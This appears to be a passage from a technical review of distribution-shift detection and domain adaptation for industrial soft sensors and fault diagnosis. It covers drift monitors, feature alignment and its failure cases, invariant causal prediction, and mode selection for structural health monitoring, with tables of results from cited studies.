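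A small D from few samples does not prove that the relation is intact. In *Evidence Before Expansion* (2026), Oda adds a third option, "defer", to the choice between reusing an old model and training a new one. One martingale accumulates evidence that D/ln 2 is above a tolerance τ, another accumulates evidence that it is below 3τ, and the system defers until the evidence from one of them is strong enough. In simulations of borderline changes, repeatedly checking ordinary confidence intervals led to a decision in 64% of runs, and that decision was close to chance. Methods designed for repeated checks deferred in 90% to 97% of runs, but took roughly twice as long to decide in clear cases. The result also depends on the tolerance. In one test with τ at 0.03 instead of 0.01, the system reused the old model for a new relation in half the runs.

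### How the two monitors compare

The benchmark in *What Changed?* has four kinds of stream, with ten runs of each. Every stream has 20,000 labelled samples, and any change comes halfway through. Two kinds have a concept shift, with a moving threshold in SEA and a new classification rule in STAGGER. The third kind has a pure covariate shift, and the fourth does not change. DDM and ADWIN, from the previous section, detect rising error rates, and D3 is a classifier that uses only the inputs.

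| Monitor | False-alarm rate | Missed changes | Delay in samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classifiers | 0 | none | 500–1,650 |
| WATCH, reimplemented | 0.20 | 60% of SEA | 34–5,506 |
| ADWIN | 0.18 | 60% of SEA | 56–5,320 |
| DDM | 0.65 | 5% | 21–660 |
| D3 | 0 | all concept shifts | 1,000 |

The monitor with two classifiers also identified the kind of change correctly in all 40 runs, though this result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 9%.

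WATCH was much faster when the change was sharp. It detected the STAGGER changes after 34 to 51 samples and recognised the covariate shift after 55 to 103. The SEA change reduces a predictor's accuracy much less, and WATCH missed it in three of five tests and detected it after 821 and 5,506 samples in the other two. Two of five unchanged streams triggered a false alarm at every threshold tried.

These figures come from the competing method's author, who reimplemented WATCH and says the new version follows the released code. The reimplementation estimates the density ratio by logistic regression, while Prinster and colleagues used a neural network in their experiments. Their simulation showed that this choice can determine whether WATCH raises an alarm. All the streams are synthetic, and none has more than one change.

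Oda's main real example is INSECTS, a public stream of sensor data recorded during a controlled temperature cycle. Both the inputs and the relation changed at each of its five documented change points, with I between 0.26 and 0.31 and D between 0.13 and 0.24. The two-classifier monitor reports a changed relation in such cases. WATCH's rule would probably classify them as extreme covariate shift, since both of its martingales should raise an alarm. When the same conditions returned later in the cycle, D between the earlier and later periods was close to zero, so an operator could have gone back to an earlier model.

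In all these tests, every sample eventually gets a label. Delaying the labels by 1,000 samples delayed the detection of concept shifts by exactly as much but did not affect the measure of the inputs. A laboratory that reports three results a day would need more than five months to supply 500 labels, and almost six weeks to supply the 116 that WATCH needed on the medical data. At that pace, engineers may have to look for the cause in other evidence. The soft-sensor method of Zong and colleagues uses a language model to read shift logs and maintenance records along with a few process signals. It estimates whether an error is more likely to come from a measurement bias, a change of scale or load, different dynamics or a changed output relation, then applies a limited correction to the soft sensor's output. The method needs usable records and assumes that the main operating condition rarely changes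 within an interval.

### When leaving the predictor alone is wrong

Oda also tested whether the diagnosis saves anything. After each alarm, one policy always retrained the model on 2,000 recent labels. A second retrained it only if the relation, and not just the inputs, had changed. A third never retrained it.

| Policy | Accuracy, SEA | Accuracy, STAGGER | Accuracy, covariate shift | Labels used after covariate shift |
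|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 0.867 | 0.604 | 0.894 | 0 |
| Always retrain | 0.917 | 0.862 | 0.896 | 2,000 |
| Retrain if the relation changed | 0.917 | 0.862 | 0.894 | 0 |

After the covariate shift, retraining with 2,000 labels raised accuracy by only 0.002. *TRACE* (2026) points out that even when the relation has not changed, a model retrained on shifted inputs may do better or worse in its original condition, which matters if the plant returns to that condition.

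The result depends on the predictor still being right where the inputs have moved. Oda reasons that the predictor can be left alone because an intact relation keeps it correct at every point. This holds only if the predictor had learned the relation at those points. In condition C it had not, and its squared error is about 36 although the relation is unchanged. The monitor would avoid this mistake because it would report "incomparable" and the operator would collect data.

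That safeguard would miss a smaller shift in the same direction. Suppose x1 now has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. I is then about 0.53, below the limit of 0.62, and D is zero, so the monitor reports that only the inputs have changed. But half of the samples now lie beyond the cap, and the predictor's mean squared error has risen from 0.25 to 4.75, a 19-fold increase that would remain if the predictor were left alone.

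*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) describes the same problem for classifiers. The inputs may concentrate in a region that was rare in the training data, revealing that the old model never had the right boundary there, or they may enter an entirely new region. Cai and colleagues' first classifier, trained only on young people, needed more data for this reason.

So the kind of change can help the operator choose a remedy, but only the error shows whether the predictor needs one. In the example with x1 around 3, nearly a third of the residuals would fall outside the control chart's limits of ±1.5, and the chart would raise an alarm after about three labels on average. An operator who knows that the relation is intact could then leave the term 2 x2 unchanged and label samples with x1 above 3 next.

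## Is it enough to make features look alike in both conditions?

When the error has probably grown but there are no labels yet from the new condition, an engineer can change the predictor's features. The usual method, alignment, adjusts the features until their distributions match in the two conditions. A predictor fitted on reference labels then uses the aligned features in the new condition.

The simplest alignment subtracts from each input its average within each condition. In the artificial example, this changes the mean squared error as follows.

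| Condition | Reference predictor | After centring each condition |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 9.25 |
| B | 9.25 | 9.25 |
| C | about 36 | about 81 |

In condition A, x1 really has risen by 1, which adds 3 to the output. Centring removes that information. In condition C, centring removes a rise that adds 9 to the output. In condition B, the inputs have not changed, so there is nothing to align.

Centring would be the right correction for a faulty gauge. Suppose the true x1 still has a mean of 0 but now has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the gauge reads 1 too high. The readings then have exactly the same distribution as in condition A, yet centring reduces the reference predictor's error from 9.25 to 0.25. Whether to centre therefore depends on why the inputs shifted, which we can't determine from the inputs alone.

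### How the methods work

More elaborate methods also match the spread or shape of the distributions. Some use maximum mean discrepancy, which some monitors also use to compare windows of data. Adding this measure to a neural network's training loss trains the network to learn features that predict the reference labels and have a small discrepancy between conditions. *Domain Adaptation via Transfer Component Analysis* (Pan, Tsang and colleagues, 2011) introduced transfer component analysis, which looks for a few combinations of the inputs with a small discrepancy. The method also requires these combinations to keep a fixed amount of variance, because constant features would match perfectly but be useless. The basic version ignores the labels, so it can discard a combination that the prediction needs.

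Adversarial training replaces the fixed measure with a second network, the condition classifier, which learns to predict a sample's condition from its features. The feature extractor learns to predict the reference labels well and to make the condition classifier fail. The best-known version is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN).

For soft sensors, engineers often use partial least squares (PLS), which copes with many correlated instruments and few samples. It builds features one at a time, each a weighted sum of the inputs. The aligned version chooses the weights w of a feature by minimising

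‖X − y wᵀ‖² + λ |wᵀ C(ref) w − wᵀ C(new) w|.

In the first term, X holds the centred reference inputs, one row per sample, and y holds their labels. This term gives a large weight to inputs that vary together with the output. In the second term, C(ref) and C(new) are the covariance matrices of the inputs in the two conditions, so wᵀ C w is the variance of the feature in each condition. The term penalises any difference between the two variances, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The method uses no labels from the new condition, and with λ = 0 it is ordinary PLS.

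In condition A, the variance of x1 has fallen from 1 to 0.25 and x2's has not changed, so the penalty is 0.75λ times the squared weight of x1. A large λ pushes that weight towards zero, even though x1 is a consistent feature and more important than x2. The penalty can also miss changes, because a rise in one input's variance can cancel a fall in another's. *Moment-Based Domain Adaptation* (2020) avoids this by penalising an upper bound on the difference.

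An alternative is to reweight the reference samples and leave the features unchanged. *High-Dimensional Nonsparse Regression under Covariate Shift via Importance-Weighted Partial Least Squares* (2026) splits the error in the PLS coefficients into an estimation error and a discrepancy between the coefficients that suit the two conditions. More reference data reduces only the estimation error. In the earlier example where x1 moved to a mean of 3, the best straight line has a slope of 3 in the reference condition and 1.5 in the new one, and collecting more ordinary reference samples does not reduce this difference.

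### The error bound behind alignment

Much of the work on alignment relies on a bound that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a classifier chosen from a given class,

new error ≤ reference error + D + J.

D is a distance between the two input distributions. It is the largest difference between the two conditions in how often a pair of classifiers disagrees, taken over all pairs in the class. J is the smallest sum of reference error and new error that any single classifier in the class can reach. Estimating the first two terms from samples adds another term, which shrinks as the samples grow.

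Training on reference labels reduces the first term, and alignment reduces D. Nobody can measure J without labels from the new condition. This would matter less if J were fixed, but J depends on the features that the classifiers use, so alignment can increase J while it reduces D.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which J rises from 0 to 1. The reference inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −0.5 and label 0 below. The new inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5 and label 0 above. A classifier that predicts 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no errors in either condition.

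Adding 1 to every reference input and subtracting 1 from every new one spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1, so they align perfectly. But label 1 now belongs to the upper half in the reference condition and to the lower half in the new condition. Any prediction at a given point is therefore right in one condition and wrong in the other. A classifier's two error rates add up to 1, so one that makes no errors on the reference data misclassifies every new sample.

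Replacing each new input x with 2 − x would have worked. This also spreads the new inputs evenly between 0 and 1, and it puts label 1 in the upper half in both conditions. Both transformations reduce the distance between the features to zero, but the error in the new condition is 0% with this one and 100% with the earlier one. Without labels from the new condition, an alignment method can't determine which transformation is right.

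### When the proportions of the labels differ

Perfect alignment also makes a classifier predict each class at the same rate in both conditions. Suppose engineers staged faults to collect data, so half of the reference samples come from faulty machines, but only a tenth of the new samples do. In each condition, the classifier's error rate is at least the difference between the rate at which it reports faults and the true share of faults. Because the true shares differ by 40 percentage points, the two error rates add up to at least 40 points. A classifier with no errors on the reference data is therefore wrong on at least 40% of the new samples.

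Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound that also covers incomplete alignment:

reference error + new error ≥ ½ (d(labels) − d(features))²,

provided that d(labels) is at least as large as d(features). Here d is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. In the example, d(labels) is 0.38, so with perfect alignment the errors must add up to at least 7%. This is much weaker than the 40% from direct counting. The bound also gives no warning about the swapped labels, because both classes are equally common in both conditions there.

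A soft sensor has the same problem. If its features have the same distribution in both conditions, its estimates do too, so they cannot reflect a real change in the average output. When that average changes by 3 units, as in condition A, the mean absolute errors in the two conditions must add up to at least 3 units.

Zhao and colleagues trained a DANN on digit images from three collections with different class proportions. In all four transfers they plotted, accuracy in the new condition rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the reference data kept rising. Relying only on the reference accuracy would have meant training for too long. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that combining invariant features with a low reference error is "fundamentally flawed" when class proportions differ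 between conditions.

### Where alignment has helped

Alignment often works in practice despite these results. An early example for soft sensors is *A Novel Method for Designing Transferable Soft Sensors and Its Application* by Shahabadi Farahani, Nadali and colleagues (2020). They used adversarial training to estimate the power output of gas turbines from fuel flow, a vane angle and the weather. The data came from five turbines of the same class at one power station. When they transferred a model from one turbine to another, alignment reduced the mean squared error on all five, by factors between 1.2 and 5.1. The average error fell from 0.0197 to 0.0090.

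Training on the other four turbines without alignment did better still, with an average of 0.0067, and adding alignment reduced this to 0.0049. Variety in the reference data therefore helped at least as much as alignment. Some early methods could not use this variety. *Machine Learning Methods for Small Data and Upstream Bioprocessing Applications* (2025) notes that two alignment methods for soft sensors accept only one reference condition.

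Alignment worked well in a recent study from the air-conditioner maker Midea. In *Transfer Learning for Tonal Noise Prediction in VRF Units*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated the hum of an outdoor unit's compressor under 19 settings of a refrigerant valve, treating each setting in turn as the new condition, for which the model had no labels. With vibration sensors as inputs, ordinary PLS was within 3 decibels on 86.8% of samples and aligned PLS on 99.6%. The largest gain was with the valve closed, where the mean squared error fell from 25.7 to 1.6. The inputs from that setting formed a separate cluster, so alignment can succeed even when the conditions barely overlap.

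With temperatures as inputs, only 48% of the estimates were within 3 decibels. Leaving out two valve settings, closed and self-regulating, raised this to 95%. Su and colleagues explain that these settings change how the noise arises, and that vibration is more directly linked to the sound than temperature is. They give no figures for ordinary PLS on the temperatures, so it is unclear whether alignment helped or hurt with those inputs.

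Results for fault diagnosis need more caution. In *When Does Domain Adaptation Help on Physical Vibration Sensors?*, Nagaswetha and Pathak (2026) point out that the accuracies above 99% common in this field usually come from tests in which the training and test data come from the same bearing. A network can then recognise the bearing instead of the fault. Their own task was to tell healthy bearings from those with a damaged inner or outer ring. They trained on data from a shaft turning at 1,500 revolutions per minute and tested at 900, and no bearing appeared in both the training and test sets.

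The table gives the accuracy of a Fourier neural operator, a network that works on the frequencies of a signal. The last column gives its accuracy when the signal was first resampled by shaft angle, which keeps the fault frequencies in the same place at any speed.

| Alignment, without new labels | Accuracy, original signal | Accuracy, resampled signal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Matching covariances | 0.63 | 0.76 |
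| Adversarial | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Trained on labels from the new speed | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The discrepancy method nearly matched training on new labels, but it was reliable only on the resampled signal. Over nine runs, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.33 on the original signal, compared with 0.06 after resampling. The three states were about equally common in both conditions, which favours alignment.

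On the resampled signal, the same methods lowered the accuracy of a convolutional network from 0.43 to about 0.3, no better than guessing among three states. Nagaswetha and Pathak tuned the strength of the alignment on the other network, so better settings might have avoided some of this damage. Validation on reference data would not have revealed it. All 27 versions of the convolutional network that they tried without alignment scored 0.99 or 1.00 on that data, but none exceeded 0.44 at the new speed.

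### Should a model remove information about the operating condition?

Several recent papers question whether alignment should treat every trace of the operating condition in the features as a nuisance. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) warns that suppressing these traces can distort structure the predictor needs. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging working-condition-related features for enhanced cross-domain remaining useful life prediction*, argue that features tied to the operating condition help predict how long an aircraft engine will last. *Global-focal Adaptation with Information Separation for Noise-robust Transfer Fault Diagnosis* (2025) objects that direct alignment assumes the conditions are similar enough and all parts of the data are equally hard to transfer.

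How much a change in operating conditions interferes with fault diagnosis depends on which condition changes. Han, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Operating Conditions for Learning-based Multi-condition Fault Diagnosis*, compared changes in speed and load on a real gearbox. Changing the speed shifts the frequencies in the vibration signal, while changing the load mainly alters the signal's strength. They trained a network to find fault features that hold across conditions, then kept those features fixed and replaced the network's classifier with a simpler one.

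When the speed switched between 2,000 and 1,500 revolutions per minute, the original classifier recognised a broken tooth with 80% accuracy and the replacement with 95%. When the load switched between 20 and 15 newton metres, both classifiers reached 100%. Han and colleagues conclude that large changes in operating conditions can hide fault information and lead the classifier to overfit. Both speeds seem to have been in the training data, so this was probably not a test on a new condition. In a plot of the learned features, samples still separated clearly by speed as well as by fault, so the replacement classifier did well even though the features did not look alike in both conditions.

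### Condition-guided selective adaptation

In August 2026, Liu, Liu and colleagues proposed a compromise called condition-guided selective adaptation in *Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems Under Unknown Operating Conditions*. The method removes some of the information about the operating condition and uses the rest to choose which new samples to learn from.

Before deployment, a network trains on labelled data recorded while the torque varied. A second network is trained to estimate the torque from the features, and the feature extractor is trained to prevent this. The strength of this adversarial term rises from 0 to nearly 1 by the middle of training, so the network can first learn to recognise faults. The torque estimate always retains some information, a mixture of torque and fault type that Liu and colleagues call the residual condition response.

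After deployment, the method keeps a frozen copy of the network and updates a second copy, the student. For each batch of unlabelled samples, it takes these steps:

1. The student gives its diagnoses.
2. The frozen copy assigns each sample a provisional label, a confidence and a residual response.
3. The method accepts a sample if the confidence exceeds 0.9 and the response is within 0.05 of the average of the previous 50.
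4. The student trains on the accepted samples, using the provisional labels.

The third step relies on machines usually staying in one state for a while, so a sudden jump in the response suggests that the provisional label may be wrong. In the gearbox data, labels were less accurate when the jump was larger. The same trend was weaker in the motor data.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on a gearbox and an electric motor, each with a healthy state and three faults. In each test stream, the machine started healthy and had a fault from halfway through, and the data covered three torques.

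| Method | Accuracy, gearbox | Accuracy, motor |
|---|---|---|
| No updating after deployment | 81.5% | 81.0% |
| Best of six other methods that update without the training data | 83.2% | 83.1% |
| Tri-Training, which keeps the training data | 88.1% | 86.1% |
| Condition-guided selective adaptation | 91.8% | 90.7% |

The clearest gain came on the motor with an unbalanced supply voltage at 40 newton metres, well above the training maximum of 30. The method reached 72%, and no other method exceeded 48%. However, two of the four torques that the paper counts as outside the training range are exactly at its upper limit. The speed also stayed constant, so the tests don't cover changes in speed, which Han and colleagues found harder.

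The comparison favours the new method, because its competitors all started from a network without adversarial training. On the gearbox data, a plain network reached 77.9%, a standard DANN 86.2%, and the version with continuous torque 86.8%. Updating that version on confident samples alone raised the result to 90.3%, using the residual response alone raised it to 91.0%, and combining them raised it to 91.8%. So most of the improvement came from adversarial training and from updating at all. The residual response, which uses leftover condition information, added 1.5 percentage points to the confidence filter's result, and the full method had a standard deviation of nearly 4 points between runs.

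### What to check before aligning without labels

Whether to align the features depends on why the inputs changed. Alignment is appropriate if a gauge has shifted or a sensor is mounted differently, but if the load or feedstock has really changed, it may remove information that the predictor needs. If the relation between inputs and output may have changed, alignment does not guarantee accurate predictions, as *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) also stresses.

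They should then estimate whether the output's average or the mix of classes has changed. Production totals or maintenance records may be enough. If engineers at a plant know that faults are rare in the new condition but half of the reference samples are faulty, they should rebalance the reference data before aligning any features.

A trial on old data can catch some failures. If labels exist from several past conditions, engineers can hide the labels from one condition, align the features to it and compare the result with the unaligned predictor, as Su and colleagues did with their valve settings. The trial should keep each machine's data entirely in either the training set or the test set, and fix the alignment strength and the number of training steps. The result is weak evidence about a new condition that differs from all the past ones.

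A small distance between the aligned features cannot replace these checks, since it was zero for both transformations in the swapped-label example. One label would be enough to reject the wrong transformation there. If the aligned and unaligned predictors disagree on many new samples, those are the samples to send to the laboratory first.

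## How can features whose relation to the output holds be found?

Alignment requires features that relate to the output in the same way in both conditions, and these features cannot be identified from the new inputs. The physics of the machine and labels from several past conditions can provide some evidence. Other methods look for stable structure in ordinary process data, but they require stronger assumptions.

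### Testing features on past conditions

A model built on the causes of an output should predict as well after someone intervenes on the inputs as it did before, while a model built on mere correlations can go badly wrong. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, reverse this idea. They look for models that predict equally well in every past condition, because the causal model is very likely to be one of them. Their method, invariant causal prediction, works as follows:

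1. Choose a subset of the features and fit one regression of the output on it, using data from all past conditions.
2. Test whether the residuals have the same distribution in every condition.
3. Keep the subset if the test finds no difference, then repeat for all other subsets.
4. Report the features that appear in every subset kept.

The last step ensures that if the true set of direct causes passes the test with probability 95%, every reported feature is a direct cause with at least that probability. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues adapted the method to prediction in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2018). Of the subsets that pass the test, their version uses the one with the lowest error on held-out data.

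Suppose an engineer has plenty of labels from the reference condition of the artificial example and from conditions A and B. In A, the mean of x1 rose to 1, and in B, the coefficient of x2 changed from 2 to −1. The table shows the regression fitted to each condition separately.

| Features used | Reference | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| x1 | 3 x1 | 3 x1 | 3 x1 |
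| x2 | 2 x2 | 3 + 2 x2 | −x2 |
| x1 and x2 | 3 x1 + 2 x2 | 3 x1 + 2 x2 | 3 x1 − x2 |

Only x1 on its own gives the same line in all three conditions, so x1 passes and x2 fails. But x1 passes only if the test compares the average output at given feature values. A test of the whole residual distribution would reject x1 as well, because the variance around its line is 4.25 in the first two conditions and 1.25 in condition B. The original theory assumes that the output responds to its causes in the same way in every condition, which is untrue in B. The strict method would therefore reject every subset and report no features, from which the engineer can at least tell that an assumption has failed.

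The result also depends on x1 and x2 being independent. If their correlation were 0.5, a line fitted to x1 alone would have a slope of 4 in the reference condition and 2.5 in condition B. The engineer would then have to compare coefficients from a regression on both features, where the coefficient of x1 is still 3 in both conditions.

### How many past conditions are enough?

The method compares labelled conditions, so it needs at least two. They must also differ in ways that make unsuitable subsets fail. Without condition A in the example, the regression with no features would pass too, since the average output is zero in both remaining conditions. No feature would then appear in every accepted subset, so the original method would report no features. The version for prediction would still choose x1.

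No number of past conditions guarantees that a feature's relation to the output will hold in the next one. Suppose each change of condition has a 20% chance of altering that relation. Four past conditions include three changes, so the relation would have held across all four 51% of the time. It would have held across 11 conditions 11% of the time.

The number of labels per condition matters less if small changes are harmless. A test at the 5% level needs about 100 labels in each of two conditions to detect a change of 0.2 in the coefficient of x2 with 80% probability. But missing this change would raise a predictor's squared error only from 0.25 to 0.29.

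A feature can also fail the test because the regression has the wrong shape. If the past data included condition C, where x1 is near 5 and its effect has levelled off, a straight line in x1 would fail even though the relation had not changed. A curve that levels off at 3 would pass. Searching every subset is impractical for plants with many inputs, because the number of subsets grows from 128 with seven inputs to more than eight billion with 33.

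*Discussion of "Causal inference using invariant prediction"* (2016) points out that analysts can rarely check the results of causal discovery on the data at hand. When the goal is prediction, the engineer can at least test the selected features on a past condition that was not used to select them, as with alignment.

### Comparing how two structures vibrate

Physics can help even when there are no labels from the new condition of the kind the predictor needs. In *Physics-informed transfer learning for SHM via feature selection* (SHM is structural health monitoring), Poole, Gardner and colleagues (2025) use labelled data from one structure to locate damage in a similar one from its vibrations. They assume that the new structure has been measured only before any damage.

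A structure vibrates in several modes, each with its own natural frequency. A mode shape describes how far each point moves in that mode, and so where the structure strains most. Damage there would affect the frequency most. If two structures have the same mode shape, damage in the same place should change that mode's frequency in a similar way, even if their frequencies differ.

The modal assurance criterion (MAC) measures this similarity:

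MAC = (aᵀb)² / ((aᵀa)(bᵀb)),

where a and b list the movements of two modes at corresponding sensors. It is 1 if the shapes are the same up to a scale factor and 0 if they have nothing in common. For example, the shapes (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) have a MAC of 1, while (1, 2, 3) and (1, 0, −1) have a MAC of 0.14.

The method pairs each reference mode with the most similar mode of the new structure. It then searches for the set of modes that maximises

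−(classification loss on reference data) + λ × (average MAC of the pairs),

with a penalty for using the same mode twice. The first term favours modes that reveal damage, and the second favours modes that behave alike in both structures. Finally, the method rescales each feature x of the new structure:

z = (x − m(new)) / s(new) × s(ref) + m(ref),

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation in healthy data. Unlike centring on all the new data, this preserves the shift caused by damage, because only healthy data determine the correction.

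Poole and colleagues first simulated 20 structures, each a chain of ten masses with one to three extra connections to the ground. A classifier used the ten natural frequencies to identify whether a structure was healthy or which of nine springs was damaged. Across pairs of structures, they correlated the accuracy after rescaling with several measures of similarity. The correlation was 0.82 for the average MAC between healthy mode shapes. It was −0.14 for maximum mean discrepancy, which uses only unlabelled data, and 0.04 for a distance based on how easily the two structures' data can be told apart. A distance computed with all the damage labels had a correlation of −0.91, so the healthy mode shapes predicted accuracy nearly as well as the labels did.

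They then tested mode selection on 342 transfers between simulated structures and on two real helicopter blades, one metal and one carbon fibre. The table gives the accuracy on the new structure. Class-by-class alignment gives the new samples provisional labels and aligns each class separately.

| Method | Simulated structures | Metal to composite blade | Composite to metal blade |
|---|---|---|---|
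| No alignment | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Rescaling | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Rescaling, then transfer component analysis | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Rescaling, then class-by-class alignment | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Selected modes, rescaling | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Selected modes, rescaling, then class-by-class alignment | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the simulated structures, selecting modes raised accuracy by 13 percentage points, while more elaborate alignment of all ten frequencies did not improve it on average. Using seven of the ten frequencies gave the best result. An accuracy of 0.58 still leaves many errors, partly because some pairs of structures respond to damage very differently.

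Poole and colleagues count a transfer as negative if a method does worse than rescaling alone. They describe the rate of negative transfer as low when modes are selected, and as relatively high when the two further alignment methods are used without selection, but they give no percentages. Their baseline differs from a model trained only on data from the new condition, which would need labelled examples of damage on the new structure.

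For the blades, using only the fourth and fifth modes worked best. The first three were also similar in both blades, but they responded less to the damage, and including them reduced accuracy. A consistent feature can therefore be of little use. This limits the method, because lower modes tend to be the most similar across structures but the least sensitive to damage.

The perfect scores call for some caution because class-by-class alignment used unlabelled data from every damage state of the new blade, which an operator would not have before the damage occurred. The scores of 0.85 and 0.89 are closer to what the method could achieve on a new blade. The damage was also simulated, using a small mass scaled to each blade's weight and attached at matching positions. Poole and colleagues note that real cracks grow differently in metal and in composites.

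Too few sensors can make different modes look alike. In a simulated beam with measurements only along its centre line, a twisting mode looked almost identical to a bending mode, because the centre line barely moves when the beam twists. An engineer who relied on the MAC to match modes could pair two that respond differently to damage.

### Shared dynamics in process data

A chemical plant rarely offers such a direct physical test. Some soft-sensor methods instead look for features that evolve in the same way in both conditions. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Dynamic Latent Variable Modeling for Quality Prediction of Multimode Processes*, build each feature t as a weighted sum of the inputs and require the same coefficients to predict its next value in both conditions:

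t(k + 1) = b1 t(k) + … + bs t(k − s + 1) + noise.

The method, transfer dynamic latent-variable regression, also chooses the weights so that recent values of t predict the reference labels and the predictions have a similar variance in both conditions. It needs no labels from the new condition. If a few become available (15 in the simulations), a second model learns to predict the remaining errors, and the operator adds the predicted error to the original prediction.

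Yang and colleagues tested the method on a polyethylene process that makes three grades of plastic, with 95, 90 and 145 labelled samples. The laboratory takes six to eight hours to measure the melt index, which describes how easily the molten plastic flows. The method had lower errors than ordinary partial least squares and several alignment methods, and the correction usually reduced its errors further. However, the results use the best number of past values, s, for each transfer, so tuning may explain part of the improvement.

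They also used data from a debutanizer, a refinery column that removes butane. Six alignment methods that ignored time did better than ordinary partial least squares, but worse than a version of it that modelled the process dynamics using only reference data. In a separate simulation, aligned partial least squares without dynamics did worse than the ordinary version.

Feature decomposition goes further by separately encoding the information that the conditions do not share. *Self-Tuning Transfer Dynamic Convolution Autoencoder for Quality Prediction of Multimode Processes* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses one encoder for shared features and a private encoder for each condition. The shared and private features together must reconstruct the inputs, and a penalty discourages overlap between them. Only the shared features are used to predict the output. Training also aligns these features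 across the two conditions and makes them follow the same dynamics in both.

The test rig separates air, water and oil, and the network estimated the pressure in the separator from 16 other measurements. In all six transfers between three operating modes, the decomposition had lower errors than the alignment methods. When Yang and colleagues removed both the shared dynamics and the maximum mean discrepancy from the training, it still had lower errors than three of those methods in two transfers, which suggests that separating private information helped. With 200 labels from the new mode, a correction based on the private features reduced the error by a further 2.8% in the only transfer for which they give a percentage. Either the relation had changed little in that transfer, or the correction recovered little of the change.

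Without new labels, both methods would still treat x2 as a shared feature in condition B. Similar dynamics may make a stable relation more plausible, but someone who knows the process has to judge whether that inference is sound.

### Causal selection for soft sensors

Chen, Li and Zio (2026), in *Causal Feature Selection Framework for Stable Soft Sensor Modeling*, try to identify causes from a single labelled series. They reason that if an input drives the output, the output's recent history should contain traces of the input. For each moment, the method finds past moments with a similar output history and averages their input values to estimate the current input. The correlation between the estimated and actual inputs measures the causal strength. Repeating the calculation with different time lags shows how long the input takes to act.

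One version measures the total influence of an input, including influence that passes through other inputs. A second version uses partial correlation to remove that indirect influence. Both keep the lagged inputs whose influence exceeds a threshold. Chen and colleagues choose this threshold by validation error.

They tested both versions on the debutanizer and on a stirred-tank reactor, training on the earlier data and testing on the last part of each series. The table gives the root mean squared error, with all variables scaled from 0 to 1. "Worst" is the largest error across different splits of the earlier data into training and validation sets.

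| Features | Debutanizer, average | Debutanizer, worst | Reactor, average | Reactor, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.122 | 0.123 | 0.141 | 0.145 |
| Chosen by correlation | 0.106 | 0.117 | 0.095 | 0.100 |
| Chosen by conditional mutual information | 0.128 | 0.131 | 0.087 | 0.094 |
| Total causal influence | 0.099 | 0.110 | 0.077 | 0.091 |
| Direct causal influence | 0.103 | 0.103 | 0.079 | 0.082 |

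Total influence gave the lowest average errors, while direct influence gave the lowest worst-case errors. This is encouraging evidence that the selection is stable, but the test data came from later in the same process, not from an identified new condition. The worst case was also taken over divisions of the data, so it is little guide to how the sensor would perform after a change of feedstock.

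The method can miss variables that matter more under new operating conditions. It found little influence from the debutanizer's top pressure or the reactor's feed flow, although both should affect the output. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range in which the plant keeps these variables. If operators later choose a different pressure, a soft sensor that gives it little or no weight could fail. The method also selected some readings of the debutanizer's bottom temperatures, which Chen and colleagues describe as effects of the butane content, so the selected features were not all causes.

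Another approach, called stable learning, reweights the samples. If a causal input and a non-causal one are correlated, a regression can assign part of the causal input's effect to the non-causal one. *Stable Learning for Trustworthy Modeling in Industrial Processes With Small Samples* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this correlation by shuffling each input separately, training a classifier to tell shuffled samples from real ones, and giving real samples that look shuffled more weight in the regression.

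Reweighting samples to find stable features needs a lot of data. Cao and colleagues trained models with 33 inputs on 300 samples from the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant, and tested them under normal operation and various faults. Reweighting alone raised the average error from 2.66 to 3.52. Adding 5,000 artificial samples, interpolated from the real ones, reduced it to 1.59 without reweighting and 1.39 with it. With 500 or 2,000 artificial samples, reweighting still made predictions worse overall. Most of the improvement came from the artificial samples, and reweighting is unlikely to find the stable features when only a few hundred real samples are available.

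### Do causal features generalise better?

*Causal Regularization* (2019) describes a growing belief that models have to be causal to generalise across conditions. Nastl and Hardt tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), using 16 prediction tasks from areas such as health, employment and education. In every task, predictors that used all available features were more accurate than predictors that used only causal features, in both the original and the new domain. Using only causal features also did not reduce the loss of accuracy in moving to the new domain.

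This is strong evidence against choosing causal features by default, at least for data of this kind. It does not refute the theory of Peters and colleagues, which concerns whether a model's accuracy stays the same under interventions, not how high it is. Non-causal features can carry information about unrecorded causes, and they remain useful if their relation to the output changes only moderately.

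Causal selection can discard a feature that improves predictions. Suppose the artificial example had an extra instrument, x3, that measures the output directly, with its own noise of variance 0.25. Causal selection would discard x3 because it is an effect of the output. However, the best predictor averages x3 and 3 x1 + 2 x2, which halves the mean squared error from 0.25 to 0.125. If x3 later reads 4 units too high, the prediction shifts by 2 and the error rises to 4.125. Discarding x3 therefore reduces the average error only if the instrument is faulty in this way more than about 3% of the time.

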